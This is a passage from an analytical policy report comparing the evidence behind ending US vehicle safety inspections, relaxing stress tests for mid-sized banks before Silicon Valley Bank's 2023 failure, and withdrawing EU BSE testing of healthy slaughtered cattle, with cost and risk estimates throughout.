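Defect rates also provide evidence in favour of inspections. *Failure rates and data driven policies for vehicle safety inspections in Pennsylvania* (Peck, Matthews and colleagues, 2015) combined inspection and registration records. According to Ratchet+Wrench's *New Study Shows Importance of Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs*, it found that 12% to 18% of light vehicles in the state fail at first each year, which means more than a million vehicles need repairs. Many people had assumed the figure was about 2%, a mistake the study corrected. But Hoagland and Woolley object that Pennsylvania never changed its rules during the study, so it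 does not show what would happen without inspections.

In *Economic and Safety Considerations*, a study for the Texas state police, Murphy, Jiang and colleagues (2018) found that Texas crashes involving a defective vehicle were at least three times as likely to be fatal as other crashes. Some of that gap may arise because police examine cars more carefully after a death.

### Why finding defects may not prevent crashes

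Virginia's inspectors found safety problems in 1.4 million vehicles in 2014, or 19% of the state's total, and rejected 700,000 of them for brake problems. It seems strange that fixing so many faulty brakes would not prevent crashes. There are several possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

Few crashes result from vehicle defects. GAO puts the share of crashes that involve a failed component at 2% to 7%, and the Transportation Department told GAO that a component failure was the last event leading to the crash in only 2%. If defects play a part in 5% of crashes and inspections prevent a third of those, crashes would fall by less than 2%, a real benefit but smaller than the effect of, say, a change in petrol prices. The parts industry has used a much higher figure. Auto Care Association's *Vehicle Safety Inspection* attributes 35% of all crashes to component failure, particularly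 of tyres or wheels. This appears to misread a federal statistic, which found that tyre problems accounted for 35% of the roughly 2% of crashes that investigators blamed on the vehicle.

Many drivers would also have made the repairs without an inspection. A crash caused by bad brakes nearly always damages the driver's own car, so most drivers already have a good reason to fix them. This weakens the usual economic case for inspections, which, as Poitras and Sutter explain it, is that drivers may spend too little on maintenance because neglected brakes also put other people at risk. An inspection that catches a worn brake pad in March may only bring forward a repair that the owner would have made in May.

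To test whether inspections forced owners to spend much more on repairs, Poitras and Sutter looked at how many cars at least 12 years old were on the road from 1953 to 1967. Higher repair spending would make old cars less attractive and reduce their numbers. Their numbers did not fall, and the repair industry's revenue did not rise. The test is clever but not very sensitive, because new tyres or brake pads might not cost enough to make someone scrap a car.

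Inspectors also miss faults, and a car that passes in January can have bald tyres by autumn. Drivers who know their brakes are weak may leave more room ahead, and may stop doing so once a mechanic has approved the car.

An experiment in Norway in the late 1980s helps to separate these explanations. Researchers assigned more than 200,000 cars to yearly inspections, a single inspection in three years, or no inspections beyond the usual random roadside checks. The inspected cars were in better condition, so drivers would not have made all of those repairs without inspections. But the three groups had the same crash rates. This is the strongest evidence that the repairs did little for safety, although Norwegian roads and cars of the 1980s were different from American ones today, and even drivers in the third group knew that their cars might be checked at the roadside.

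A New Zealand study is more favourable to inspections. It found that inspecting cars every six months rather than every year was associated with 13.5% fewer defects and 8% fewer crashes, though the confidence interval for the reduction in crashes was 0.4% to 15%.

### What the studies cannot detect

None of the studies can rule out a small benefit from inspections. About 560 people died on New Jersey's roads in 2018. If car failure played a part in 3% of those deaths, that is about 17 people. If ending inspections raised that number by a quarter, about four more people would die each year, too few to distinguish from the normal variation between years. Hoagland and Woolley also had only about five years of data after the repeal, which may be too short for the effects of neglected maintenance to build up.

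Data on less serious harm are worse. The best national database covers only fatal crashes, which are about 0.5% of the total. Police at a crash rarely have time to check a car's brakes, and some drivers blame the car for their own mistakes, so crash records can miss real defects or include false ones. Traffic tickets are also hard to interpret. The Associated Press's *Car Safety Tickets on Rise in New Jersey* (2015) reported that tickets for damaged windscreens rose by nearly 39% after the repeal and tickets for worn tyres by 10%, while tickets for faulty brakes fell. Cars may have got worse in some ways, or police may have started checking them more closely because garages no longer inspected them.

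An overlooked result in the study by Acharya and colleagues suggests how large the benefit might be. The share of fatal crashes with a recorded defect was about 0.7 percentage points lower when a state had inspections. The researchers gave this result little weight because their model explained less than a tenth of the variation, but a model that explains little of the variation can still estimate an effect correctly, and this estimate is more plausible than 5.5%.

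Whether inspections are worth their cost depends on which of the two estimates is right. In Pennsylvania, for example, 946 people died in 2018 in crashes that involved only passenger cars registered in the state. Hoagland and Woolley cite a 2009 estimate that motorists spend $260 million to $600 million for every 11 million vehicles inspected, roughly the size of the state's fleet.

| Assumed effect of inspections | Deaths prevented a year | Cost per death prevented |
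|---|---|---|
| 5.5% fewer deaths | About 55 | $5 million to $11 million |
| 0.7% fewer deaths | About 7 | $40 million to $90 million |

The Transportation Department values a prevented death at more than $13 million in its analyses. By that measure, inspections would be roughly worth their cost in the first case, even after adjusting the 2009 costs for inflation, and far too expensive in the second. Counting prevented injuries would improve both figures, but probably not enough to justify inspections in the second case.

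### Whether the evidence drove the repeals

If research had persuaded states to end inspections, repeals should have followed the studies. Mostly they did not.

| Years | Main evidence | Programmes ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 to 1982 | Few studies, with mixed results | Ten states |
| 1983 to 1994 | More mixed results; Norwegian experiment finds no effect on crashes (1992) | None |
| 1995 to 2002 | Merrell and colleagues find no effect on deaths or injuries (1999) | South Carolina, Arkansas, Oklahoma |
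| 2003 to 2014 | Little new American research | District of Columbia, New Jersey |
| 2015 to 2026 | GAO finds no clear effect (2015); Hoagland and Woolley find none (2018); Acharya and colleagues find fewer deaths (2023) | Mississippi, Utah, Texas, New Hampshire |

The largest wave of repeals came when the federal penalty ended, before most of the research existed. No state on GAO's list ended its programme in the next 12 years, although the Norwegian experiment appeared in that period. GAO concluded in 1990 that inspections seemed to have some safety benefit, and it urged NHTSA to support them again.

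In later repeals, officials did cite the safety evidence, but usually together with savings. Oklahoma's Senate said in 2001 that there was no proof inspections reduced accidents and that ending the programme would save residents $12 million. In 2010, New Jersey officials cited a lack of conclusive data and a fiscal crisis. The research had been much the same for a decade, but the state's budget had changed. Officials expected to save $17 million a year, though Insurance Journal (2014) put the figure at about $12 million.

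New research seems to have made little difference in the other direction either. The study for the Texas state police came out five years before the state's repeal, and the paper by Acharya and colleagues appeared in May 2023, while Texas legislators were still working on the bill. States that kept their inspections had the same research available as those that ended them. In a separate 2002 paper, Sutter and Poitras attributed the survival of inspection programmes mainly to the political effort repeal takes, and less to lobbying by garages.

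Lack of proven benefit is still a better reason for repeal with vehicle inspections than it was with chemical plants. States that ended inspections could draw on decades of crash data, a large experiment abroad and several careful comparisons, which together make a large benefit unlikely.

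## Stress tests for mid-sized American banks, 2010 to 2026

The argument over bank stress tests rests mostly on one bank, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), whereas researchers could study vehicle inspections by comparing millions of cars in many states. In 2018 Congress released many mid-sized banks from yearly tests of whether they could survive a severe recession. In 2019 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, which also supervises the country's largest banks, made the tests less frequent for others. SVB, which had lobbied for the change, failed in March 2023 before its first Fed test.

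Under the old rules, the Fed would have stress-tested Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) from 2020. But the Fed's 2022 test assumed falling interest rates, and SVB failed because rates rose, so the test would probably have missed the danger. The Fed also relaxed its rules on liquidity and supervision, and those changes probably contributed more to the failure than the lack of stress tests did.

### How a stress test works

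A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes. When borrowers default, capital absorbs the losses, so depositors are at risk only once the capital runs out. Regulators compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total that counts ordinary business loans in full and government bonds at little or nothing.

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a crisis. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) first designs a hypothetical recession. In the scenario it published in February 2026, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Fed's models then use data on each bank's loans and investments to project its income and losses over about two years. Finally, the Fed checks whether the bank's capital would fall below the minimum of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets.

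Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $12 billion of capital, a ratio of 12%. In the test's hypothetical recession, it earns $5 billion but loses $9 billion on bad loans. Its capital falls to $8 billion, or 8%, so it passes because it stays above the 4.5% minimum. The Fed then uses the four-point fall to set the bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold in normal times, which is never less than 2.5%. Leaving aside an adjustment for dividends, this bank would need 4.5% plus 4%, or 8.5%, to avoid limits on its dividends and bonuses.

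In its June 2026 stress test, the Federal Reserve projected $708 billion of loan losses at 32 banks. Their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points because income offset most of the losses, and every bank stayed above the minimum.

Banks have also had to run their own stress tests, known as company-run tests. Each bank uses its own models and can add scenarios that fit its weaknesses, such as a slump in the industry to which it lends most.

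### From $50 billion to $250 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Fed to set stricter standards for bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered capital, liquidity, stress tests and plans for winding the company up if it failed. Smaller banks with more than $10 billion in assets only had to run their own annual stress test, as SVB did from 2014 to 2018.

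In May 2018 Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act with votes from both parties. It raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion and let the Fed decide which standards to apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed did so in October 2019 in its "tailoring rule", which sorts large banks into four categories by size and other signs of risk, such as foreign business. Most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion went into the lightest category.

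| Total assets | Stress tests before 2018 | Stress tests after the 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion to $50 billion | Company test every year | None required |
| $50 billion to $100 billion | Fed test every year, company test twice a year | None required |
| $100 billion to $250 billion | Fed test every year, company test twice a year | Fed test every two years for most banks |
| $250 billion or more | Fed test every year, company test twice a year | Fed test every year, company test every year or every two years |

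Supporters of the 2018 Act argued that a bank with less than $250 billion in assets was less likely to endanger the rest of the financial system, so it did not need the same rules as the largest banks. Regional banks lobbied hard for the higher threshold. *Failure of SVB Oversight* (Rosengren and Comati, 2026) quotes Senate testimony from March 2015 in which Greg Becker, SVB's chief executive, urged Congress to raise the threshold, citing the "low risk profile of our activities and business model". He argued that the stricter standards would limit SVB's lending without making it meaningfully safer.

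The general argument is reasonable, because complying with complex rules costs a simple regional bank a lot and brings little public benefit. But Rosengren, a former president of the Boston Fed, and Comati found that SVB's share of uninsured deposits (those above the government's insurance limit) was close to the 99th percentile among banks with $10 billion to $250 billion in assets throughout the decade before it failed. A threshold based mainly on size gave SVB the same relief as a bank with hundreds of thousands of small, insured depositors.

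The 2019 rule included some measures of risk, but they took effect too slowly to affect SVB. SVB crossed the threshold for short-term wholesale funding only in December 2022. This would have triggered a reduced liquidity requirement, but not until the last quarter of 2023, more than six months after the bank failed.

### The failure of March 2023

Most customers of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) were technology start-ups and their investors. As money poured into start-ups, SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put most of the new deposits into long-term bonds. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and the bonds lost market value because new ones paid more. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 94% of deposits were uninsured, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

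On 8 March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling bonds and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, when regulators closed it. Two days later regulators closed Signature Bank in New York. The government guaranteed every deposit at both banks because it feared that runs would spread to other banks. Both had less than $250 billion in assets, so the rescue undercut the claim that banks of this size pose little danger to the system.

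### What the Fed's 2023 review found

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, ordered and oversaw a review of the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). Staff who had not supervised the bank wrote it in about six weeks, and the Fed published it in April 2023. The review attributed the failure first to SVB's managers and directors. From July 2022 SVB repeatedly failed its internal liquidity test, which estimates whether a bank has enough cash for a run. Its managers arranged more borrowing capacity, but not fast enough, and switched to less cautious assumptions. Earlier that year a model had shown that SVB was exceeding its own limit on interest rate risk, and the managers had responded by assuming that depositors would stay longer.

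The review also blamed the Fed's supervisors, who saw many of these problems but acted slowly. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have committed SVB to fixing its risk management, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

The review's most disputed finding was that the 2018 Act, the 2019 rule and a softer approach to supervision had weakened oversight of SVB. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting, although no written policy required this. Partly because of the pandemic, planned supervision hours at SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing quickly.

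### Would a stress test have caught it?

The Federal Reserve calculated that under the old rules SVB would have had its first Fed stress test in 2020 and another every year after that, for a total of three before it failed. Under the new rules, its first was due in 2024. The higher threshold was only part of the reason for the delay. SVB passed $100 billion in average assets in June 2021, but a transition period exempted it from the 2022 test, and the next one for its category was two years later.

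These tests would have been much less likely to expose the problem. Central banks usually cut interest rates in a recession, so recession scenarios usually include falling rates. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) notes that the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed that rates on Treasury securities (US government bonds) would fall and stay very low.

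Whether a bank passes can depend on whether the test assumes that interest rates rise or fall. Suppose the example bank also holds $20 billion of bonds, which lose about 5% of their value for each point that rates rise and gain as much for each point that rates fall. If rates fall by two points in the recession, the bonds gain $2 billion and the bank ends with $10 billion of capital, or 10%. If rates rise by four points, the bonds lose $4 billion and the bank ends with 4%, which is below the minimum. A test that assumes only falling rates would therefore miss the risk from these bonds and make the bank look safer for holding them.

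The Fed also used fewer scenarios after the 2018 Act. With more scenarios, it would have had more room to test for rising rates, but the old law did not require it to.

Even a stress test with rising interest rates would have missed most of the losses because of accounting rules. A bank that promises to hold a bond until it matures can value it at roughly what it paid, regardless of later price changes. Rosengren and Comati report that only about 20% of SVB's securities were outside this category when it failed. Capital rules ignored losses on that 20% both before and after 2018.

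For the other 20%, the "available-for-sale" bonds, SVB had chosen to leave unrealised losses (falls in the value of unsold bonds) out of its capital. The Congressional Research Service notes that this option existed before the 2018 Act. But the old rules excluded banks with more than $10 billion of foreign exposure, and the Fed's review found that SVB had been above that level since mid-2020. Counting the losses would have reduced its capital ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the minimum.

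Rosengren and Comati think a stress test would have helped more than this suggests, because any test with much higher interest rates would probably have forced SVB to change its business model. That is probably right, but the Fed was not running such a test. The old rules might still have produced one, because they would have required SVB to run its own tests twice a year and consider scenarios specific to its business. However, SVB had already run annual tests from 2014 to 2018, when it relied on much the same mix of uninsured deposits and long-term bonds, and it did not change course. In 2022 its managers rewrote their assumptions to get back within a limit, so they would probably not have designed a harsh test for themselves.

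### Liquidity and supervision

The liquidity rules provide better evidence that the changes of 2018 and 2019 mattered. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it could lose in a 30-day crisis, and large banks must keep the ratio at 100% or more. Without the changes, SVB would have had to meet the full requirement. The Fed's review estimated that SVB would have fallen short at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023, with its ratio lowest, at 73%, in September 2022.

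| Requirement | Rules that applied to SVB in March 2023 | Rules without the 2018 and 2019 changes | How SVB would probably have done under the older rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed stress test | First test in 2024 | Every year from 2020 | Passed, if the scenario had falling rates |
| Capital after unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds | Counting them was optional | Compulsory | Passed, with 10.4% at the end of 2022 |
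| Liquidity coverage ratio | None yet | 100% | Failed, with 83% in February 2023 |
| Net stable funding ratio (long-term funding) | None yet | 100% | Passed |

SVB would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets to meet the liquidity requirement in February 2023. That shortfall implies an assumed outflow under the rule of about $80 billion over 30 days. SVB faced withdrawals of more than $140 billion in two days, so the extra assets could not have saved it once the run had started. But the requirement might have prevented the run, because SVB would have had to start fixing its finances a year earlier. SVB would also have had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter, so customers and investors might have seen the weakness sooner.

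The Congressional Research Service doubts that the liquidity rules were suited to SVB's problem. It notes that they give Treasury securities the best treatment even if their price has fallen, so a bank could meet the rules while running a large interest rate risk. This criticism of the design is fair, but SVB would have failed the liquidity test anyway, perhaps partly because the rules limit how far a bank can rely on certain kinds of asset and SVB held mostly mortgage-backed bonds.

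The change to supervision may have mattered even more. In July 2018 the Fed raised the asset threshold for supervision by its large-bank team from $50 billion to $100 billion. The review estimated that this delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. When SVB moved to that team in 2021, the number of people supervising it grew from about 8 to 20, and by that November they had found six basic weaknesses in how it managed liquidity. A team of that size three years earlier might have found them before SVB tripled in size, when they would have been much easier to fix. But the supervisors had more than a year to act on their 2021 findings and did not act in time, so an earlier start would not have guaranteed a better result.

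### A second review with a different conclusion

Kupiec (2023), a banking economist, told the Senate in May 2023 that the 2018 Act had "nothing to do with the failure". He argued that nobody needed a stress test to see that SVB was in trouble, because its public filings showed that it was probably insolvent at market prices by early March 2023. His point about the filings is good, but the people who could have read them did not force SVB to change, and a required ratio gives a supervisor a reason to act that depends less on personal judgement. That argument has limits too, because SVB broke a Fed regulation by failing its internal liquidity test, and supervisors still treated the shortfall as an operational problem.

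The Fed has since commissioned another review. Michelle Bowman, who had voted for the 2019 rule as a Fed governor, became vice chair for supervision in 2025 and hired the consulting firm Starling to conduct it. Its first findings came out on 18 September 2026. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reported that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main vulnerabilities by March 2022. Starling blamed their delay in acting partly on a long-standing "culture of risk aversion", in which staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. It concluded that the delay was not caused by the 2018 changes or by any directive from Randal Quarles, the vice chair who led the 2019 rulemaking and left that post in October 2021.

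Critics doubt Starling's independence. In a June 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators complained that the firm appeared to have close connections to Quarles. The 2023 review had a similar weakness, since the official who oversaw it wanted tighter rules. The new findings were also preliminary. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) described them as an assessment of what three earlier government reviews had concluded.

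The reviews conflict less than their sponsors' argument suggests. Starling's conclusion is about why supervisors were slow in 2022, while the liquidity estimates in the 2023 review are about what the old rules would have required of SVB, whoever supervised it. A culture of waiting for certainty is also a reason for fixed requirements, which leave supervisors fewer judgements to make.

In October 2026, Bowman went further and said that none of the 54 findings supervisors issued to SVB from 2019 addressed its core interest rate and liquidity risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 review, which lists six liquidity findings from November 2021 and one on interest rate models from November 2022. However, those findings concerned SVB's models and procedures and did not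 tell it to hold fewer long-term bonds or find steadier depositors.

More research on SVB is unlikely to settle what the missing tests would have done. The answer depends on guesses about which scenarios the Fed would have used, how SVB's managers would have reacted and whether supervisors would have insisted on changes. SVB might have kept its foreign business below $10 billion to avoid the strictest rules. The 2023 review warned that it is difficult to divide blame among several causes from a single event.

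Signature Bank is only a partial comparison. Most of the stricter standards never applied to it because it had no holding company, so its failure shows that a bank could fail in March 2023 without the 2018 Act contributing. But the run on Signature followed the run on SVB, so Signature might have survived if SVB had. Researchers could compare companies on either side of the audit exemption thresholds, but the same method would not work here because too few banks have between $50 billion and $250 billion in assets, and too few of those banks fail.

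### Proposals to tighten the rules

After the failures, Barr wanted to reverse part of the 2019 rule. Cleary Gottlieb's *Recent Bank Failure Reports Point to Increased Scrutiny of US Banks* lists the ideas then in circulation, including more frequent stress tests for more banks and a requirement that more banks issue long-term debt, which could absorb losses in a failure. In 2023 regulators proposed two rules for banks above $100 billion. One was the debt requirement, and the other would make these banks count unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds in their capital. Regulators had adopted neither when Barr gave up the supervision post in early 2025.

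Bowman had wanted an independent review before the Fed changed any rules, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023). Wanting better evidence is reasonable, but the first findings of that review took another three years, and by then she was in charge of supervision.

### Public models and frozen buffers

The next changes to stress testing were ones that banks wanted. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would revise the tests because of an "evolving legal landscape", probably a reference to recent Supreme Court decisions that had made it harder for agencies to defend their rules. The next day, bank trade groups sued the Fed, arguing that it should take public comment on its models and scenarios, as agencies normally must for a rule. The parties then asked the court to pause the case. According to PwC's *Our Take* (2025),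 the Fed committed to publishing its models and seeking comment each year on its scenarios and on important model changes.

Banks reasonably complained that they could not see the models behind the stress test, which determines how much capital they must hold, and that their required buffers could change a lot from year to year. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, one extra percentage point in its buffer means $10 billion more capital. Bowman, quoted by the ABA Banking Journal (2025), also objected that there was no "meaningful appeals process". In a statement that the Federal Reserve (2025) published, one supporter of the changes argued that public comments would help the Fed improve its models and that more openness would increase confidence that the test was fair.

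Barr voted against the proposals in October 2025. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that publishing the models would help banks game the test and lead to lower capital requirements, leaving the public with "illusory comfort". For example, if a published model assigned the same loss rate to every loan with a certain credit rating, a bank could sell the safest loans in that group and buy the riskiest, which pay more interest, without changing its test result. Banking Dive reported that Barr had suggested separating the tests from capital requirements. Banks would then have less to gain from gaming the tests, and the Fed would be freer to try unusual scenarios, but banks would also face weaker consequences for failing.

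For 2026 the Fed kept running the stress test but temporarily suspended its main consequence, the setting of banks' capital buffers. In February it froze the buffers until 2027, when it could recalculate them with models that had been through public comment. The June test therefore had no effect on how much capital banks had to hold. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the fall in capital in June was the smallest since the Fed reformed the test in 2020.

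The Fed adopted the changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. From 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two annual tests, if the bank took part in both. A bank whose results implied buffers of 3% one year and 5% the next would need a 4% buffer. Averaging smooths out random swings, but a bank that suddenly takes more risk faces only half of the resulting buffer increase at first.

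TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*, a Brazilian report on the decision, gives the Fed's estimate that the changes will cut yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing the total capital banks must hold. Barr, the only dissenter, said they would significantly weaken the test. Results from 2027 onwards will give some evidence of who is right, though total capital could stay the same even if banks learned to hide risk from the models.

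The debate over disclosure has largely ignored the problem that SVB exposed. The main 2026 scenario still assumed that interest rates would fall, though by less than in the 2025 scenario, and the Fed counted the resulting rise in bond prices as a gain for banks. Rosengren and Comati found that many of the banks that depended most on uninsured deposits at the end of 2022 still ranked near the top in 2025, as did many of those with the largest holdings of bonds they had promised to keep to maturity. They found no bank that combined the two risks as SVB had.

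## Testing slaughtered cattle for BSE in the European Union, 2001 to 2015

In 2001 the European Union (EU) began requiring BSE ("mad cow disease") tests on all healthy cattle over 30 months old sent for slaughter. It raised the minimum age for testing in 2009 and 2011, and from 2013 it let 25 of its 27 member states stop testing healthy cattle. Officials kept testing the animals most likely to have the disease. They had results from tens of millions of cattle, so they could estimate how many cases each change to the rules would miss, whereas nobody knows what the missing stress tests at Silicon Valley Bank would have found.

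### The disease and the test

BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy) is a fatal disease that destroys the brains of cattle. The commonly accepted cause is a prion, an abnormal form of a protein. Scientists identified the disease in Britain in 1986 and traced it to feed containing meal made from the remains of other cattle and sheep (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026, *Possible alignment of the EU BSE surveillance with the new WOAH provisions*). People who eat infected tissue can develop variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which is also fatal.

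The EU protects cattle mainly through a ban on such feed, which it introduced in 1994 and widened in 2001. It protects people mainly through a rule from 2000 that requires abattoirs to remove and destroy the tissues that carry most of the infection, such as the brain and spinal cord.

Until 2000, authorities mostly relied on farmers and vets to report sick animals. That year BSE turned up in cattle that looked healthy at slaughter, so reporting was missing cases. In Regulation 999/2001, the European Parliament and the Council therefore required a rapid test for healthy slaughtered cattle over 30 months old and at-risk cattle over 24 months old. At-risk cattle were those that had died on the farm ("fallen stock"), gone for emergency slaughter or shown signs of illness at inspection. The test uses brain tissue, so it works only on dead animals.

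The European Commission's *TSE Roadmap* (2005), its first plan for loosening the BSE rules, stated that testing was meant to show whether the feed ban and the removal of risky tissue were working, and was not a public health measure. It added that testing had also raised consumer confidence. But in 2010 the Commission wrote that testing also ensured that no BSE cases were slaughtered for food.

The later claim is too strong, because the test detects prions only late in an incubation period of several years, and most infected cattle die before then. But the 2005 statement slightly understates the test's usefulness, since the test identified about 1,000 infected animals among healthy slaughtered cattle between 2001 and 2004.

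### What it cost to find a case

The European Commission's *TSE Roadmap 2* (2010) gives the results for the first nine years. Its case counts cover all cattle, including sick and dead ones, while its cost figures are for cases found at slaughterhouses.

| Year | Cattle tested (millions) | BSE cases | Cost per case found at slaughter (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 8.5 | 2,167 | 1.2 |
| 2002 | 10.4 | 2,124 | 1.4 |
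| 2003 | 11.0 | 1,376 | 1.6 |
| 2004 | 11.1 | 865 | 2.6 |
| 2005 | 10.1 | 561 | 3.4 |
| 2006 | 10.1 | 320 | 4.9 |
| 2007 | 9.7 | 175 | 8.5 |
| 2008 | 10.1 | 125 | 14.2 |
| 2009 | 7.5 | 67 | 10.1 |

The cost per case also depended heavily on the animal's age. From 2001 to 2004, laboratories tested 6,715,000 healthy cattle aged 30 to 35 months, at an average of about €45 each, and found one infected animal for €302 million. Among healthy cattle of all ages, they found one case in every 34,743 tests, so finding each case cost about €1.56 million (34,743 × €45). Among at-risk cattle, they found one in every 1,572 tests, at a cost of about €71,000 per case.

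Cattle under 48 months old accounted for more than half of the tests on healthy animals but only 13 of the roughly 1,030 cases. Some of these cattle were younger than the age at which EU law required testing. Testing 6.4 million healthy cattle under 30 months old cost €289 million and found no cases.

Finding a case at slaughter also prevented little human exposure, because abattoirs were already removing the riskiest tissue. A study for the Food Standards Agency (2010), Britain's food regulator, estimated that every £1 million spent on the test kept 0.9 infectious doses out of the British diet. One dose is the amount that would infect half of a group of cattle if each ate that much.

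However, cost per case is a poor guide to when to stop testing, because it rises as a disease disappears, even if the test is still useful for showing that the disease has not come back. A better measure is the size of the smallest outbreak the authorities would still notice.

### Raising the age limit

The 2005 plan proposed to raise the age limit gradually, with each increase depending on the latest test results. Age was a sensible criterion because infected cattle were getting older. More cases came from cattle born in 1995 than in any other year, and the average age of infected animals among healthy slaughtered cattle rose from 76 months in 2001 to 95 months in 2004. This suggested that most infected cattle had eaten contaminated feed in the mid-1990s, before the strictest controls.

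Under the 2001 regulation, a member state that showed its epidemic was improving could ask the Commission for permission to test less. The Commission decided after a committee of member states voted. Parliament and the Council did not have to pass a new law for each reduction.

| From | Legal act | Healthy slaughtered cattle that must be tested | States covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Regulation 999/2001 | Over 30 months | All |
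| 1 January 2009 | Decision 2008/908/EC | Over 48 months | 15, later joined by Slovenia and Cyprus |
| 1 July 2011 | Implementing Decision 2011/358/EU | Over 72 months | 25 |
| 1 January 2013 | Implementing Decision 2013/76/EU | None | The same 25 |

Before each step, the Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food risks, how many cases the change would miss. In July 2008 EFSA estimated that an age limit of 48 months would miss less than one case a year in the 15 states concerned. It also noted that nobody had found atypical BSE, a rare form of the disease, in an animal younger than 96 months. In December 2010 it estimated that a limit of 72 months would miss less than one case of classical BSE, the form behind the epidemic, in 2011. EFSA also estimated that ending the test in 2013 would miss less than one a year.

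Meat companies supported the change. Food Manufacture's *Meat processors welcome relaxed cattle controls* (2008) reported that the British Meat Processors Association urged the Commission to follow EFSA's advice. National authorities also had a financial interest, since the EU paid only a small part of the cost of testing. In Britain a test cost about £15, of which the EU paid £4, according to the UK government (2008). The Commission argued that diseases such as salmonella, and antibiotic-resistant bacteria, might now do more harm than BSE and deserved more of the money.

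### From a sample to no test

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 17 June 2011* (2011) let states test only a sample of their healthy cattle from January 2013. EFSA had to work out how large the sample should be, and in October 2012 it concluded that the sample could be zero for the 25 states as a whole.

EFSA compared the system with a standard from the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), which sets international rules for trade in animals. The standard calls for a 95% chance of finding at least one case if one adult animal in 100,000 has detectable BSE. With random testing, that takes a sample of about 300,000 cattle, which is three divided by the prevalence.

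In EFSA's model, testing only at-risk animals would have been enough in 2011 to detect a prevalence of one in 5.4 million. A random sample would need about 16 million cattle to do that, more than the EU ever tested in a year. Testing at-risk animals could do it with far fewer because BSE was much more common among them.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 4 February 2013* (2013) ended the sample testing, retroactive to 1 January. The Cattle Site's *BSE Testing Legilslation Change Confirmed Across Most of EU* (2012) reported that the change would save the EU budget €36 million a year.

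This result depended on treating the cattle of 25 countries as one herd. FoodNavigator's *EFSA recommends reduction in BSE testing* (2012) reports EFSA's finding that some countries, including Austria, Italy and Poland, would still need to test a small number of healthy cattle to meet the 95% level on their own. A small outbreak in one of them would therefore be somewhat easier to miss than the EU-wide figure suggests.

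### When countries stopped

The decision allowed states to stop testing healthy slaughtered cattle but did not require them to. Britain stopped in 2013. Meat Management's *BSE testing of healthy cattle over 72 months can be stopped* reported that Jeff Rooker, who chaired the Food Standards Agency, called this proportionate after more than three years without a new case in British cattle slaughtered for meat. Germany was more cautious and raised its minimum testing age to 96 months in July 2013, according to The Cattle Site's *BSE Testing Age Raised in Germany* (2013). It ended the test in 2015.

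*The European Union summary report on surveillance* (Nonno, Ru and colleagues, 2025), EFSA's yearly account of BSE and related diseases, lists the rules that each country applied in 2024. Greece stopped testing healthy cattle only that year. France still tested healthy cattle born before 2002, but these were at least 22 years old by then, so the rule can have applied to very few. Croatia, which joined the EU in 2013, got permission to stop in 2016. Bulgaria and Romania never got permission and still had to test healthy cattle over 30 months old.

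### What the EU kept

The EU kept the feed ban, the removal of risky tissue and the tests on at-risk cattle, though most states now test at-risk cattle only if they are over 48 months old. Vets must still test any animal they suspect of having BSE, whatever its age. These rules made the withdrawal much safer than ending all BSE testing would have been, because at-risk cattle had been about 22 times as likely as healthy ones to test positive.

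Even so, the authorities would be slow to detect a failed feed ban. Classical BSE most often appears when cattle are five or six years old, so contaminated feed given to calves today might not show up in tests until the early 2030s. Testing healthy cattle would not remove that delay.

If cases stopped falling in one country, the Commission's plans allowed it to require that country to remove more tissue and, as a last resort, to ban its exports temporarily. But neither plan set a number of cases that would trigger these measures or bring back the test. So the decision to withdraw the test was tied more firmly to surveillance data than a decision to restore it would have been. Even so, the withdrawal was better tied to evidence than the audit option in EPA's 2026 chemical plant proposal, which would end the audit requirement after ten years regardless of the audit results.

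### Consumer objections

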